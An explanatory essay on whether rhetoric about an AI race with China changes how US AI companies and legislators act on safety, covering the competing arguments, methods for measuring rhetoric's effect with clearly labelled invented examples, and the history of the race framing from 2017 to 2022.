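# Does talk of an AI race with China change how AI companies and legislators act on safety?

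## The claim, the actors and the three possible answers

American politicians and AI companies often argue that the United States must stay ahead of China in artificial intelligence. The argument spread in Washington after 2017, when China's government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030, and members of both parties now use it. It tends to come up when someone proposes an AI safety rule, such as requiring companies to test powerful models before release. Opponents reply that China will not wait. Observers disagree about whether this reply leads companies and lawmakers to do more about safety, do less, or change nothing.

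China-race framing means presenting a decision about AI as a move in a contest that the United States must win against China. For example, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025), Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the committee, said the United States would beat China by innovating faster and should "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations." In March of that year, OpenAI (2025), the company behind ChatGPT, sent the White House proposals for a national AI plan, in which it described a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and asked for relief from state AI laws.

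An estimate of what China can do is different from talk of an AI race. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in 2026 that Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI across three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. Those figures don't imply any particular conclusion about safety rules. Ordinary talk of commercial competition is also different, because a company worried about losing customers to a cheaper Chinese model would have the same worry if the model came from another country.

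In practice people combine these. In its submission, OpenAI estimates that the reasoning of R1, a model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, was at best on par with several American models. It also makes a business complaint, that state laws are easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones. It then frames both as part of a contest between "democratic" and "autocratic" AI that its own policy requests would help America win.

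### Who can act on safety

A safety commitment is a public promise or legal duty to test, limit, delay, secure or disclose an AI system because of the harm it could do. In the United States, four groups can make or undo such a commitment.

Companies write frontier safety policies, which are published rules for handling dangerous capabilities in their strongest models. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, calls its own the Responsible Scaling Policy. A company can tighten or cut its policy without anyone's permission. It can also hold back a release or lobby.

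Congress can turn a promise into a legal duty. It can also limit legal duties through preemption, a federal law or order that blocks states from making or enforcing their own AI rules. OpenAI noted in its submission that preempting state laws would take an act of Congress. State legislatures matter because Congress has left them room to regulate AI. California's 2024 bill SB 1047 would have required companies to run safety tests on powerful models before release. By March 2025, OpenAI had counted 781 AI-related bills introduced in the states that year.

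The president directs federal agencies and can quickly cancel a predecessor's directions. In one of his first acts in 2025, Donald Trump rescinded Joe Biden's order requiring basic safety reports from AI companies (Arbel and Tokson, *The AI Race Isn't Real*, 2026). The executive branch also runs export controls, the US limits on selling advanced chips, chipmaking tools or computing access to China. Bradford, Li and Waxman (2025) call the October 2022 controls sweeping because they applied to American-made chip equipment anywhere in the world.

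A decision by any of these people can weaken a commitment by cutting or delaying it, or reinforce it by adding to it or tightening it. It can also redirect effort to another aim, such as keeping chips from China. Export controls are the usual example of redirection. They constrain a rival's developers without requiring American developers to test their models, although some supporters also regard them as safety policy.

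These people's safety behaviour, meaning what they do about safety, can differ from what they say. Cruz, for example, warned of China in the Senate Commerce Committee's *We Must Do Both*, "We cannot lose that race". In the same round of appearances he took credit for the Take It Down Act, which obliges online platforms to remove sexual deepfakes when victims complain. His case for the Act was about the victims and did not involve China. A politician can use the race framing and also support a new AI rule without the two being connected.

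### The case that the framing weakens safety

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, sets out this position at length in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that each month a country saves in developing AI adds more to its security than any early safety oversight could. A government that holds this belief aims to "win first, tidy up later," so it puts off regulating until its lead is safe.

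Abiri argues that the bargain makes sense only if the lead lasts, the rules slow developers down enough to matter, and arriving first adds more security than hasty deployment takes away. Abiri rejects all three assumptions. On a public ranking in which users compare chatbots, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. Yet the United States had roughly ten times as much AI computing infrastructure and had attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion. Abiri also contends that clear rules often help developers by reducing uncertainty, and that lightly governed systems would give adversaries tools for information warfare and, later, for biological weapons.

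Most of this argues that the sacrifice is a bad bargain. As evidence that the framing has led anyone to make it, Abiri mainly pairs quotations with events. Supporters of a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules, which passed the House in May 2025 but never became law, warned that America would otherwise lose to China. Trump called Biden's safeguards a threat to American technological leadership as he removed them. The quotations show that the argument is common and that powerful people use it when they deregulate, but they are much weaker evidence that those people would have decided differently without it.

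The race framing could weaken a safety commitment in two ways. The first is persuasion. A legislator who is undecided about a testing requirement hears that it would make America lose its lead, believes this, and votes no. Boine's *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy* calls narratives "central drivers" of AI law. The second is fear of falling behind, which can affect even someone the speeches don't persuade. A company would like to test a model for another month but expects a competitor to release first, so it skips the extra month. Arbel and Tokson, both law professors, warn that an arms race could put real pressure of this kind on AI labs. But OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also put pressure on one another, so a shortened test is not by itself evidence that competition with China was the cause.

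*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises the possibility that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to start once the idea of a race becomes widely accepted. American officials would then have more reason for their original fear.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim argue in *When the Chips are Down* (2026) that the American technology industry has used the story of an AI race with China to advance a broad agenda, from export controls and military partnerships to lighter regulation. Liu's companion article in Transformer, *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, gives examples. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website telling Californians that SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI." OpenAI's 2025 submission mentions China more than 30 times and invokes it in every policy proposal, including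 one on copyright. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, told Liu of an "open secret" in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

The four also think the story is wrong about China. China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, focuses on spreading AI applications through the economy and does not mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work.

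The evidence on lobbying is good, since it consists largely of the industry's own advertisements and filings. Sacks's remark is an insider's impression, and it overgeneralizes, since plenty of China bills die in committee. *Transformer* also has a stake in the wider argument. It discloses in the article that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also backed researchers and congressional fellows who appear in the story.

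### The case that it can reinforce safety

National security is one of the few reasons for government action that American politicians of both parties readily accept. People who want AI companies to test their models might therefore be more likely to succeed if they talk about China.

*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* draws on a 1990s theory by the political scientists Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde. In their account, a speaker presents a problem as an urgent threat to survival. If the audience accepts this description, the speaker gains legitimacy for measures that would normally look excessive, even if the threat isn't real. The theory leaves open what those measures will be, so a government could either suspend or impose a safety rule in the name of security.

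After Vice President JD Vance's speech at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, The Regulatory Review's *Focusing AI Governance on Qualitative Capability Leaps* (2025) described "AI security" as having replaced safety as the dominant frame. The University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) argues that the United States has a national security interest in making the race safer, and can do so without trusting China or slowing its own development.

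This could happen partly through persuasion, but the more distinctive route is a change in who makes the decisions. Once AI counts as a security matter, defence and intelligence committees can claim authority over it, and so can agencies able to examine a model on secure premises or share classified intelligence about threats. OpenAI's submission asked for much of this, proposing that the Commerce Department oversee a single point of contact for AI companies, with government testing facilities and technical standards for safeguarding frontier models (the most capable ones). Anthropic's submission, which Abiri quotes, urged federal agencies to build "robust capabilities to rapidly assess any powerful AI system."

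However, OpenAI attached conditions. Participation would be "purely voluntary", and companies that took part would be protected from state rules on frontier model security. OpenAI named SB 1047 as an example of such rules. The same document therefore used the rivalry with China to ask for both more federal testing and fewer state duties. The package's overall effect on safety would have depended on how much companies did voluntarily, which can't be determined from OpenAI's text.

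Security grounds also justify action on weapons, hacking and the theft of models more easily than action on misinformation, at least under this administration. Arbel and Tokson report that its AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled "Winning the Race", called for removing references to misinformation from federal safety frameworks. A commitment that survives by becoming a security measure may therefore cover fewer harms than it did before.

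### The case that the choice came first

The third view is that companies and politicians decide on other grounds, such as cost, ideology or donors' wishes, and cite China afterwards as justification. Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* interprets the AI labs' messaging as a means "to invite desirable forms of regulation while preventing unwanted regulation and investigation." Capelouto (2026), in *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash*, describes how China is used as an "all-purpose bogeyman" against slowing down. Liu, citing the *New Yorker*, writes that in 2017 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch."

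Chip policy seems to support this view strongly. Biden's officials cited the race as a reason to keep advanced chips from China. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, cited the same race as a reason for Chinese AI systems to run on American chips. Nvidia, which sells the chips, agrees with Sacks, while Anthropic, which does not sell them, wants tighter controls. If the race can be used to justify opposite policies, it may have little influence on which one people support.

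I would not lean on this too heavily.

The two administrations also held different beliefs about the technology. Many of Biden's advisers thought AGI might arrive soon and give its first owner lasting dominance, in which case withholding chips makes sense. Several of Trump's advisers reject that premise and define winning as the world running on American hardware and software. Officials who share the race framing could therefore sincerely favor different policies because their forecasts differ.

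In this third account, the race argument gives political cover. A senator who already dislikes a bill can more easily defend a no vote, because the bill's supporters now have to explain why they would help Beijing. Arbel and Tokson allow that companies may benefit in a similar way when they say that a race may give labs that neglect safety a "convenient alibi." The argument is only decoration if the senator would have voted no anyway, but it changes the vote if the senator would not have risked voting no without a patriotic reason. Abiri's own explanation of why the Regulation Sacrifice persists, that companies prefer freedom to accountability and politicians prefer simple stories, is close to this third account.

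### The competition is also real

It is still legitimate to mention China. In 2018 Xi Jinping told the Chinese leadership to occupy "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies" (a translation quoted by Abiri). This is compatible with Liu's point that Beijing shows little sign of rushing to build AGI, since a government can compete hard in chips and industrial software without doing so. Rules also have costs. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety and the US-China Arms Race* (2024) sets out the usual reasoning before testing it: expensive compliance slows innovation and therefore growth, and national and military power depend on growth and advanced technology. The American Security Project's *AI Arms Race 01* accepts that some regulation is necessary but warns that the United States could "regulate ourselves out of" dominance in AI.

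As evidence, Cruz says that the American and European economies were virtually identical in size in 1993, that the American one is now more than 50% larger, and that Europe's heavy-handed approach to the internet killed its technology industry. But he names shale oil and gas as the other cause of the gap, and a comparison of two economies over three decades cannot show how much economic harm a testing requirement for a few AI companies would do.

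The dispute is largely about how much safety rules slow AI development. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* grants that there is a trade-off in principle, but argues that the effect is "so small that even the sign is uncertain." Arbel and Tokson think an American lead is worth having at the margin, and want regulators to weigh it in a cost-benefit analysis, as they would for drugs or cars. An argument about China can meet that standard. OpenAI's complaint that state laws bind American developers more easily than Chinese ones can at least be checked, law by law. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, made a claim that is much harder to check when he ordered AI into a range of military systems and declared that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment."

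## How an effect of rhetoric could be measured

Abiri writes that the arms-race framing "has fostered a deregulation sacrifice in domestic policy." To test this causal claim, a researcher needs a record of what people said about China and what they did about safety. The researcher also needs an estimate of what they would have done if nobody had mentioned China, which is by far the hardest part.

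### Turning speech into data

The easiest way to measure rhetoric is to count words. For Stanford HAI's *The AI Index 2021 Report* (2021), a yearly compilation of AI statistics, the consultancy McKinsey searched the Congressional Record, the official transcript of floor proceedings, for "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning". The search did not include "AI", so it missed members who used only the abbreviation. It also treated each event in the Record as one mention, however many members spoke, so an hour of debate counted the same as a passing reference during the reading of a bill.

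Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2025* (2025) found that mentions of AI in 75 countries' legislatures rose from 1,557 in 2023 to 1,889 in 2024. Counts like this are easy to repeat and are enough to show that attention is rising, but they don't show what the speakers wanted.

Adding "China" to the search doesn't solve this. In June 2025 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing subtitled "Why U.S. AI Must Lead". Raja Krishnamoorthi, its senior Democrat, spoke about the party repeatedly, played a video of a Chinese robot dog firing a machine gun, and said China was making "an all-out push to dominate AGI". The transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), shows that he went on to say that AI from either country "should not be released until we know it is safe." He was also working on a bill, the AGI Safety Act, to require that AGI be aligned with human values.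 A keyword count would rank him among the heaviest users of the race framing, and a researcher who assumed that such talk means opposition to safety rules would misclassify him.

The alternative is hand coding, in which a person reads each statement and sorts it using written rules called a codebook. The codebook would have to record separately whether the speaker frames the decision as part of a contest with China and what the speaker wants done about safety. Krishnamoorthi would then count as using the framing to reinforce. The committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, spoke of "a new Cold War" and promoted a bill requiring location checks on advanced chips, which is redirection. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, is harder to place because he wanted America to dominate "through deregulation and acceleration" but also asked Congress for a classified programme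 to test models for the risk of losing control of them.

Hand coders make a different mistake: they read a position into a vague remark. Thomas Mahnken, a defence analyst at the same hearing, warned that the United States could fail "if we take counsel of our fears" and slow down so much that China overtakes it. One coder might record this as a call for weaker safety rules, while another might record no position because Mahnken named no rule and had said earlier that government should regulate new technology where necessary. To guard against this, researchers usually have two people code the same statements separately, without knowing how the speakers voted, and report how often the two coders agree.

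Reading is also slow. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) covered six Senate hearings, which amounted to 15 hours of testimony. One compromise is to filter by keyword and read only what remains. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of how politicians in 33 parliaments discuss AI and work, started with about 1.5 million speeches, narrowed them to 19,411 that might concern AI, and found 5,317 relevant to its topic. Nearly three quarters of the speeches that passed the AI filter were therefore off topic.

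Language models can do the reading much faster than people. However, *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) points out that the scores commercial models give to AI legislation vary with the prompt and the model. A researcher who uses a model still needs to check its scores against a hand-coded sample.

### Turning decisions into data

Votes can be hard to interpret, even though each comes with a name and a date, because Congress often votes on many things at once. The moratorium on state AI laws was one provision of a major spending bill, so a House member with no view on AI could have voted for the bill because of its tax provisions. The Senate's vote in July to remove the moratorium is much more informative, because it concerned only that provision. Votes also cover only the proposals that party leaders allow to reach the floor, so a safety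 bill that dies in committee leaves no floor vote to analyse.

Laws and company policies are best compared clause by clause, to see whether each duty became stricter, looser or optional. If a company replaces "we will pause training" with "we will consider pausing training", it now promises less, even if the policy is longer and has the same title. It helps to choose the important clauses before reading the new version, because almost any rewrite of a long document loosens something.

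The number of AI laws passed is a poor measure of how legislators act on safety. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) records 150 state AI laws in 2025, but warns that its legislative counts do not measure the significance of the laws. The report describes Colorado's law against discrimination by algorithms and Montana's law limiting what the government may restrict, to protect a "right to compute". A tally of AI laws would count the two in the same way. Texas also passed an AI act in 2025, but only after its legislature had removed most of the obligations on private companies.

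A company may decide to change its policy months before it publishes the change, and a speech made in between cannot have caused the decision. For a bill, the date legislators removed a disputed clause is usually more useful than the date a governor signed the bill.

A measure should also track compliance. Colorado's governor signed the discrimination law in May 2024, but in 2025 the state pushed its main compliance dates back to mid-2026. A dataset that recorded only signatures would show a new safety commitment in 2024 and miss the delay. For companies, it should record whether they ran the tests they promised and published the results before releasing the model. Outsiders often can't tell, though they can sometimes find indirect traces. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (Atkinson and O'Bryan, 2026) used such traces to estimate how much governments use AI, running a detector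 of machine-written text over about 3,000 public documents instead of relying on what agencies disclosed. For AI companies, the release date of a model and the publication date of its safety report are similar traces.

### Why sequence alone is weak evidence

One event following another is not enough to establish a cause. The Senate struck out the moratorium six days after the hearing on why American AI must lead, but it is hard to believe that the hearing's warnings about China saved the states' AI laws. So many events happened around that time that a writer could find a plausible predecessor for almost any decision. For the period from 17 June to 23 July 2025, the *AI Index Report 2026* lists a California report on severe AI harms, a statement by the G7 countries, the signing of the Texas act, a European code of practice and the White House's AI Action Plan.

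A confounder influences both the rhetoric and the decision, so that the two move together even if neither affects the other. Elections are the most obvious one. R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025) contrasts two Senate hearings at which Sam Altman testified. In 2023 he asked a receptive Judiciary subcommittee to regulate AI. In 2025, at the Commerce Committee, Cruz and many colleagues put beating China first and complained about European and state rules, and Altman's own approach had changed. Republicans had taken control of the Senate and the White House between the two hearings. The second hearing was also held by a different committee with a different chairman. These differences could account for both the emphasis on China and the reduced interest in regulation, so the contrast doesn't show that one caused the other.

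Product releases can similarly increase talk about both China and safety by drawing attention to AI, without either kind of talk causing the other. After chatbots became popular, the number of witnesses at congressional AI hearings rose from 18 in 2022 to 131 in 2023. A strong Chinese model gives politicians a reason to mention China and American companies a commercial reason to hurry. A security incident might make lawmakers both more worried about foreign hackers and more willing to require testing, in which case race talk would coincide with stricter rules.

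Lobbying can change the rhetoric at hearings without changing anyone's mind. Industry supplied 13% of the witnesses at AI hearings in 2017 and 2018, and 37% in the Congress that began in 2025. If industry witnesses mention China more than academics do, the average hearing will contain more race talk because different people are speaking. The same companies may also be lobbying members in private, which could change votes regardless of what witnesses say in public.

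People's existing views on regulation can also lead them to talk about a race with China. Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at R Street, told a House subcommittee that "excessive state and local mandates" would undercut America's efforts to stay ahead of China, and asked Congress to act. Worry about China may have led him to oppose state rules, or he may have opposed them already. His testimony is consistent with both explanations, so a researcher would need to look at what he said about technology regulation before the race argument became popular.

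The choice of cases can also mislead. A writer who collects only deregulatory decisions that came with quotations about China will miss cases where politicians talked about China and then passed a safety rule, or cut one without mentioning China. Listing every decision of a given kind in a given period before looking up the rhetoric avoids this problem.

The list will be short because only a few companies build the strongest models, there is one president at a time, and Congress rarely votes on AI safety. Suppose six companies revised their safety policies after a burst of race talk and five of the revisions were weaker. If each revision were equally likely to weaken or strengthen a policy, five or more of the six would be weaker about 11% of the time (7 of the 64 possible combinations), so this result would be only weak evidence of a pattern. The calculation also treats the six decisions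 as independent. Companies watch one another, and one company may weaken its policy because another did, so six revisions may provide only as much evidence as two or three independent ones.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A legislature with 200 members votes twice on a bill that requires safety tests for powerful AI models. Between the votes, a committee of 100 members holds a month of hearings about the AI race with China. Those 100 members are the exposed group, and the other 100 hear none of the discussion.

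| Invented figures | Support before | Support after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed members (100) | 60 | 45 | −15 |
| Unexposed members (100) | 60 | 55 | −5 |

The simplest measure is the before-and-after change among exposed members, 45 − 60 = −15. It suggests that the hearings cost the bill 15 percentage points of support. But support also fell by 5 points among members who did not hear the rhetoric, so something else was hurting the bill. The difference-in-differences method subtracts one change from the other:

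(45 − 60) − (55 − 60) = −15 − (−5) = −10

By this estimate, the hearings lowered support by 10 points, and support would have fallen by the other 5 anyway. The method assumes that without the hearings, support would have changed by the same amount in both groups, even if the groups differ in other ways. Statisticians call this the parallel trends assumption. Nobody can observe whether it holds, but it would be more believable if support in the two groups had moved together in earlier votes.

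In this example, the leaders of Party A also switched from supporting the bill to opposing it between the two votes, for reasons unrelated to China. Party A holds 75 of the 100 seats in the exposed group and only 25 in the unexposed group.

| Invented figures | Support before | Support after | Change in party's support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed, Party A (75) | 45 | 30 | from 60% to 40% |
| Exposed, Party B (25) | 15 | 15 | none |
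| Unexposed, Party A (25) | 15 | 10 | from 60% to 40% |
| Unexposed, Party B (75) | 45 | 45 | none |

The totals are the same as before, but support fell by 20 points within Party A, whether or not members attended the hearings, and didn't change within Party B. The difference-in-differences for each party is therefore zero. The hearings had no effect, and the 10-point difference appeared because the exposed group contained three times as many Party A members. This error is easy to miss because both groups started at exactly 60, so they looked like an ideal comparison.

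Here a researcher could discover the mistake by splitting the data by party. Splitting the data works only for causes that someone has recorded, so it would not reveal the effect of a private promise to a donor. Real AI rhetoric is also harder to study because almost everyone has been exposed to it. When a president says on television that America must beat China, every legislator hears it. Comparing members of a China committee with other legislators would then measure only the effect of hearing the argument more often, and could miss a large effect that reached both groups equally.

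### Process tracing

A single company or executive order may have no comparison group. Researchers can instead use process tracing, which tests a causal claim in one case by looking for the evidence that each step should have left behind. Suppose the claim is that a company weakened its testing policy because its executives feared Chinese competitors. If this is true, the executives must have been discussing those competitors before they settled on the change. Emails and drafts showing that they had already decided, and that someone added China to the announcement afterwards, would refute the claim. Political scientists call this a hoop test because a claim that fails it is ruled out. Passing is only weak evidence for the claim, because most American AI executives discuss China anyway.

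The other main test is to look for a smoking gun, meaning evidence that would be surprising if the claim were false. An example would be a private memo saying that the company would have kept its old policy if not for a new Chinese model. Not finding one is only weak evidence against the claim, because a company can act for that reason without anyone writing it down.

Some invented probabilities show how different the two tests are. Suppose an observer initially gives the claim a 50% chance of being true, then searches a complete set of records for one piece of evidence at a time.

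| Invented figures | Chance it exists if the claim is true | Chance it exists if the claim is false | Belief if found | Belief if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executives discussed China before deciding | 99% | 80% | 55% | 5% |
| Private memo names China as the deciding reason | 20% | 1% | 95% | 45% |
| Public announcement mentions China | 90% | 60% | 60% | 20% |

The observer's belief after finding a piece of evidence is the first percentage divided by the sum of the first two, so for the memo it is 20 ÷ (20 + 1), or about 95%. The public announcement raises the belief only from 50% to 60%, because a company that acted for commercial reasons would often mention China too. Outsiders usually have to rely on public announcements, since drafts and memos tend to emerge through leaks, lawsuits or the recollections of people who were there.

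### What data exist

Large collections of congressional speeches already exist. *Politics of Feelings* (2026) uses 1,766,113 floor speeches from 1973 to 2024, after removing procedural remarks and duplicates. *Epistemic orientation predicts legislative effectiveness among members of the US Congress* (2026) uses speeches going back to 1873 and gives each speaker an identifier, so that researchers can compare how members talk with how effective they are as legislators. Researchers could link votes on AI bills to the same identifiers. However, neither collection extends past 2024, so both miss the period when the race argument was most prominent.

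Hearings need their own data because members question witnesses, who have to answer. *C-QUERI* (2025) collects these exchanges so researchers can compare the parties, and the majority with the minority. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) includes a codebook that separates grandstanding in hearings from real requests for information. This distinction would be useful here because a member who asks how far behind Chinese laboratories are may simply want to know.

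The data closest to the question come from a LessWrong post, *What Washington Says About AGI*. Its author used one language model to research what each member of Congress had said publicly about AI and another to score the member's focus on China, from 0 (China did not figure in their views) to 100 (it was their only motivation). Most members with a record on AI mentioned China, and the most conservative were more likely than the most progressive to be motivated by China alone. The author calls the scores noisy, and the research found no substantial quotations for 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress.

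The scale also has a problem as a tool for studying safety. A member can reach 100 only by having no motive besides China, which rules out anyone who also worries about dangerous AI. High China scores would therefore tend to go with low concern about safety partly because of how the author defined the scale. Atkinson and O'Bryan also cite "Congress on Superintelligence", a collection of members' quotations that the AI Policy Network published in June 2026.

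The LessWrong author compared the scores with members' ideology but not with their votes. A limited search of research preprints found no study linking members' China framing to their votes on AI safety. One may exist, because the search did not cover political science journals or advocacy groups' scorecards. A later section covers experiments and roll-call studies on foreign threats more generally.

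### Four questions for each case

Without such a study, the evidence has to come mainly from individual decisions. The following sections apply the same four questions to each decision.

1. Did the framing come before the decision?
2. Did the person or company that decided give it as the reason?
3. What else changed at about the same time?
4. Is there a comparison case?

If the answer to the first question is no, the framing was not the original cause of the decision, though it could still have helped to defend it later. A yes to the second question is stronger evidence if the explanation was given in private or was embarrassing to the person giving it than if it appeared in a press release. The third question covers elections, lobbying, product releases and security incidents, and there will usually be at least one to list.

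A comparison case is a similar decision that had the same framing but a different outcome, or the same outcome without the framing. For example, at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, the United States declined to sign a declaration on inclusive and ethical AI that 60 countries had endorsed. Britain also declined, though its government was not presenting AI policy as a race it had to win against China. A government could evidently refuse for other reasons, so the American refusal is weaker evidence that the race argument influenced the decision than if the United States had refused alone.

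## 2017 to 2022: the race argument reaches Washington

On 20 July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The plan called for Chinese AI to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020 and for parts of it to lead the world by 2025. By 2030 China was to be "the world's primary AI innovation center" (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017), with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan.

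In the same document the State Council admitted that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and had far too few leading researchers. It also set out plans, not yet law, for a system of safety supervision, with a platform for testing AI products, accountability for designers, and "AI security assessment and control capabilities" by 2025.

American coverage concentrated on the 2030 target. Lis Siegel, a doctoral researcher at Oxford who studies the origins of the race story, said on the podcast Computer Says Maybe that many Americans misread the plan. Siegel calls the plan a "dreamy shopping list" that Chinese regions compete to carry out in return for central funding. Chinese has no articles, so the 2030 line could mean "a" primary centre rather than "the" primary centre. Some readers took a phrase in a passage on basic research to mean AGI,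 when it probably meant general-purpose models.

The misreading was only partial, because the State Council did call AI "a new focus of international competition" and wanted AI in military command and defence equipment.

Talk of an AI race also predates the plan. *Mainframes*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), searched more than 4,000 articles published by Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs from 2012 to 2019 for language presenting AI as a competition. The number of such articles grew, but their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015. The count includes rivalry between any governments or companies, so talk about China in particular could have grown while the overall share fell.

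### Zuckerberg in the Senate

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, used the argument early on in a debate about regulation, when he testified before Congress on 10 April 2018. He was there because the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on as many as 87 million Facebook users. Orrin Hatch, a Utah Republican, warned of over-regulation and asked which new laws would help. Zuckerberg said companies should obtain "special consent" for sensitive features such as face recognition, but that American companies still had to be able to innovate in those areas, "or else we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors" (CNN transcript, *Facebook CEO Mark Zuckerberg Testifies Before Congress*, 2018).

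Transformer cites this as an example of technology companies using China to head off oversight. That is a little harsh, since Zuckerberg was also proposing a consent rule and wanted lighter regulation rather than none.

Minutes earlier, when asked about election interference, he had described the contest with Russian operatives as "an arms race" and given it as a reason to have more than 20,000 people working on security and content review. Russian operatives were attacking Facebook's users, which is a reason to add safeguards, while Chinese companies were competing with its products, which is a reason to resist them. The type of threat may affect a company's position on safeguards more than how alarming the adversary sounds.

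Congress had not passed a general privacy law by the end of 2022, but there is little reason to think Zuckerberg's remark was the cause. Congress had failed to pass one for years before he made it, and the main 2022 bill stalled partly over whether it should override state laws. Facebook announced in November 2021 that it would shut down its face recognition system, citing public concern, although it still had Chinese competitors.

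### Eric Schmidt's commission

Siegel's main example of someone who spread the race argument is Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Schmidt had once favoured engagement with China. According to *The Bridge Builder* (Northrop, 2022), Schmidt wanted Google to stay there even after a major cyberattack on the company in 2009. By late 2017 he was warning loudly that China was winning at AI.

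In Siegel's account, people like Schmidt are influential because they occupy a "hybrid" position between business and government. Few officials understood AI well enough to judge claims about it, and much of the expertise was in private companies. Schmidt could speak as a technologist and also sat on the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon. He suggested a national commission on AI, defence secretary Jim Mattis wrote a letter supporting the idea, and Schmidt became the commission's chairman.

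This is good evidence that Schmidt was present at each stage and helped put the subject on the agenda, but weaker evidence that he changed what the government decided. Congress created the National Security Commission on AI in a 2018 defence bill, and The Washington Times (2021) reported that members of Congress and the secretaries of defence and commerce chose its members. In the interview, Siegel names no official who changed position after hearing from Schmidt and no draft in which Schmidt's proposals replaced others. He accepts that the story would have existed without any one or two people. The trade war had already soured relations with China. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, by Siegel and Heeks, places talk about AI within a wider revival of comparisons with the Soviet Union.

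The commission delivered its final report in March 2021. Schmidt and the vice chair, former deputy defence secretary Robert Work, wrote in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, "We must win the AI competition that is intensifying strategic competition with China." They asked for $40 billion for AI research and perhaps $35 billion for American chipmaking, and expected hundreds of billions in federal spending to follow. The commission also wanted tighter export controls, though the South China Morning Post quoted it as saying the United States could compete "without ending collaborative AI research".

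In *Chapter 7*, NSCAI also called for "an entirely new type" of test and evaluation, a recommendation that the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges* (2023) later took up. The commission argued that if AI systems routinely failed to work as designed, leaders would not adopt them and Congress would not fund them. Here race framing supported safety, but only the reliability of systems the government itself would use. The recommendation would not have required a private company to test a model before selling it to the public.

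### The October 2022 chip controls

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell China the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. Three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. He was speaking at a summit run by the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Schmidt had founded to continue the commission's work.

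Transformer, drawing on reporting by *Wired*, traces the controls to several officials who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office. One of them, Jason Matheny, had researched existential risk at Oxford before working at the commission. Some of the people who designed the controls may therefore have been concerned about dangerous AI as well as Chinese power.

### The prediction: racing reduces safety

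Before most of these events, researchers had worked out why a race might make AI less safe. The best-known explanation is a mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman.

In the model, each team has a capability *c* and picks a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c − s* wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

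Suppose the leader has capability 0.7 and the follower 0.5, both know this, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses full safety, its score is 0.7 − 1 = −0.3. The follower can beat that with any safety level below 0.8. Winning this way is worth almost 0.8 to the follower, while letting the leader win safely is worth 0.5, so the follower cuts safety. The leader foresees this and cuts its own safety level too.

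The leader can stop cutting safety at 0.4. To win, the follower would need a safety level below 0.2, which would make victory worth less than 0.2 to it. If the leader wins, the follower gets 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so it no longer gains by undercutting. The leader wins, with a 60% chance of disaster. In general, the leader's safety level is the capability gap divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

| Chance of disaster, two teams | Enmity 0.2 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
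|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gap 0.1 | 50% | 80% | 90% |
| Capability gap 0.2 | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| Capability gap 0.4 | 0% | 20% | 60% |

Race framing could raise enmity by saying that a Chinese victory would be a catastrophe, and shrink the gap the leader believes it has by saying that China has almost caught up. Schmidt and Work used both kinds of framing when they described the contest as one of values and called China "an AI peer in many areas". If the leader believes the gap is 0.2 when it is really 0.4, then at enmity 0.5 it accepts a 60% chance of disaster when it could have won by accepting 20%.

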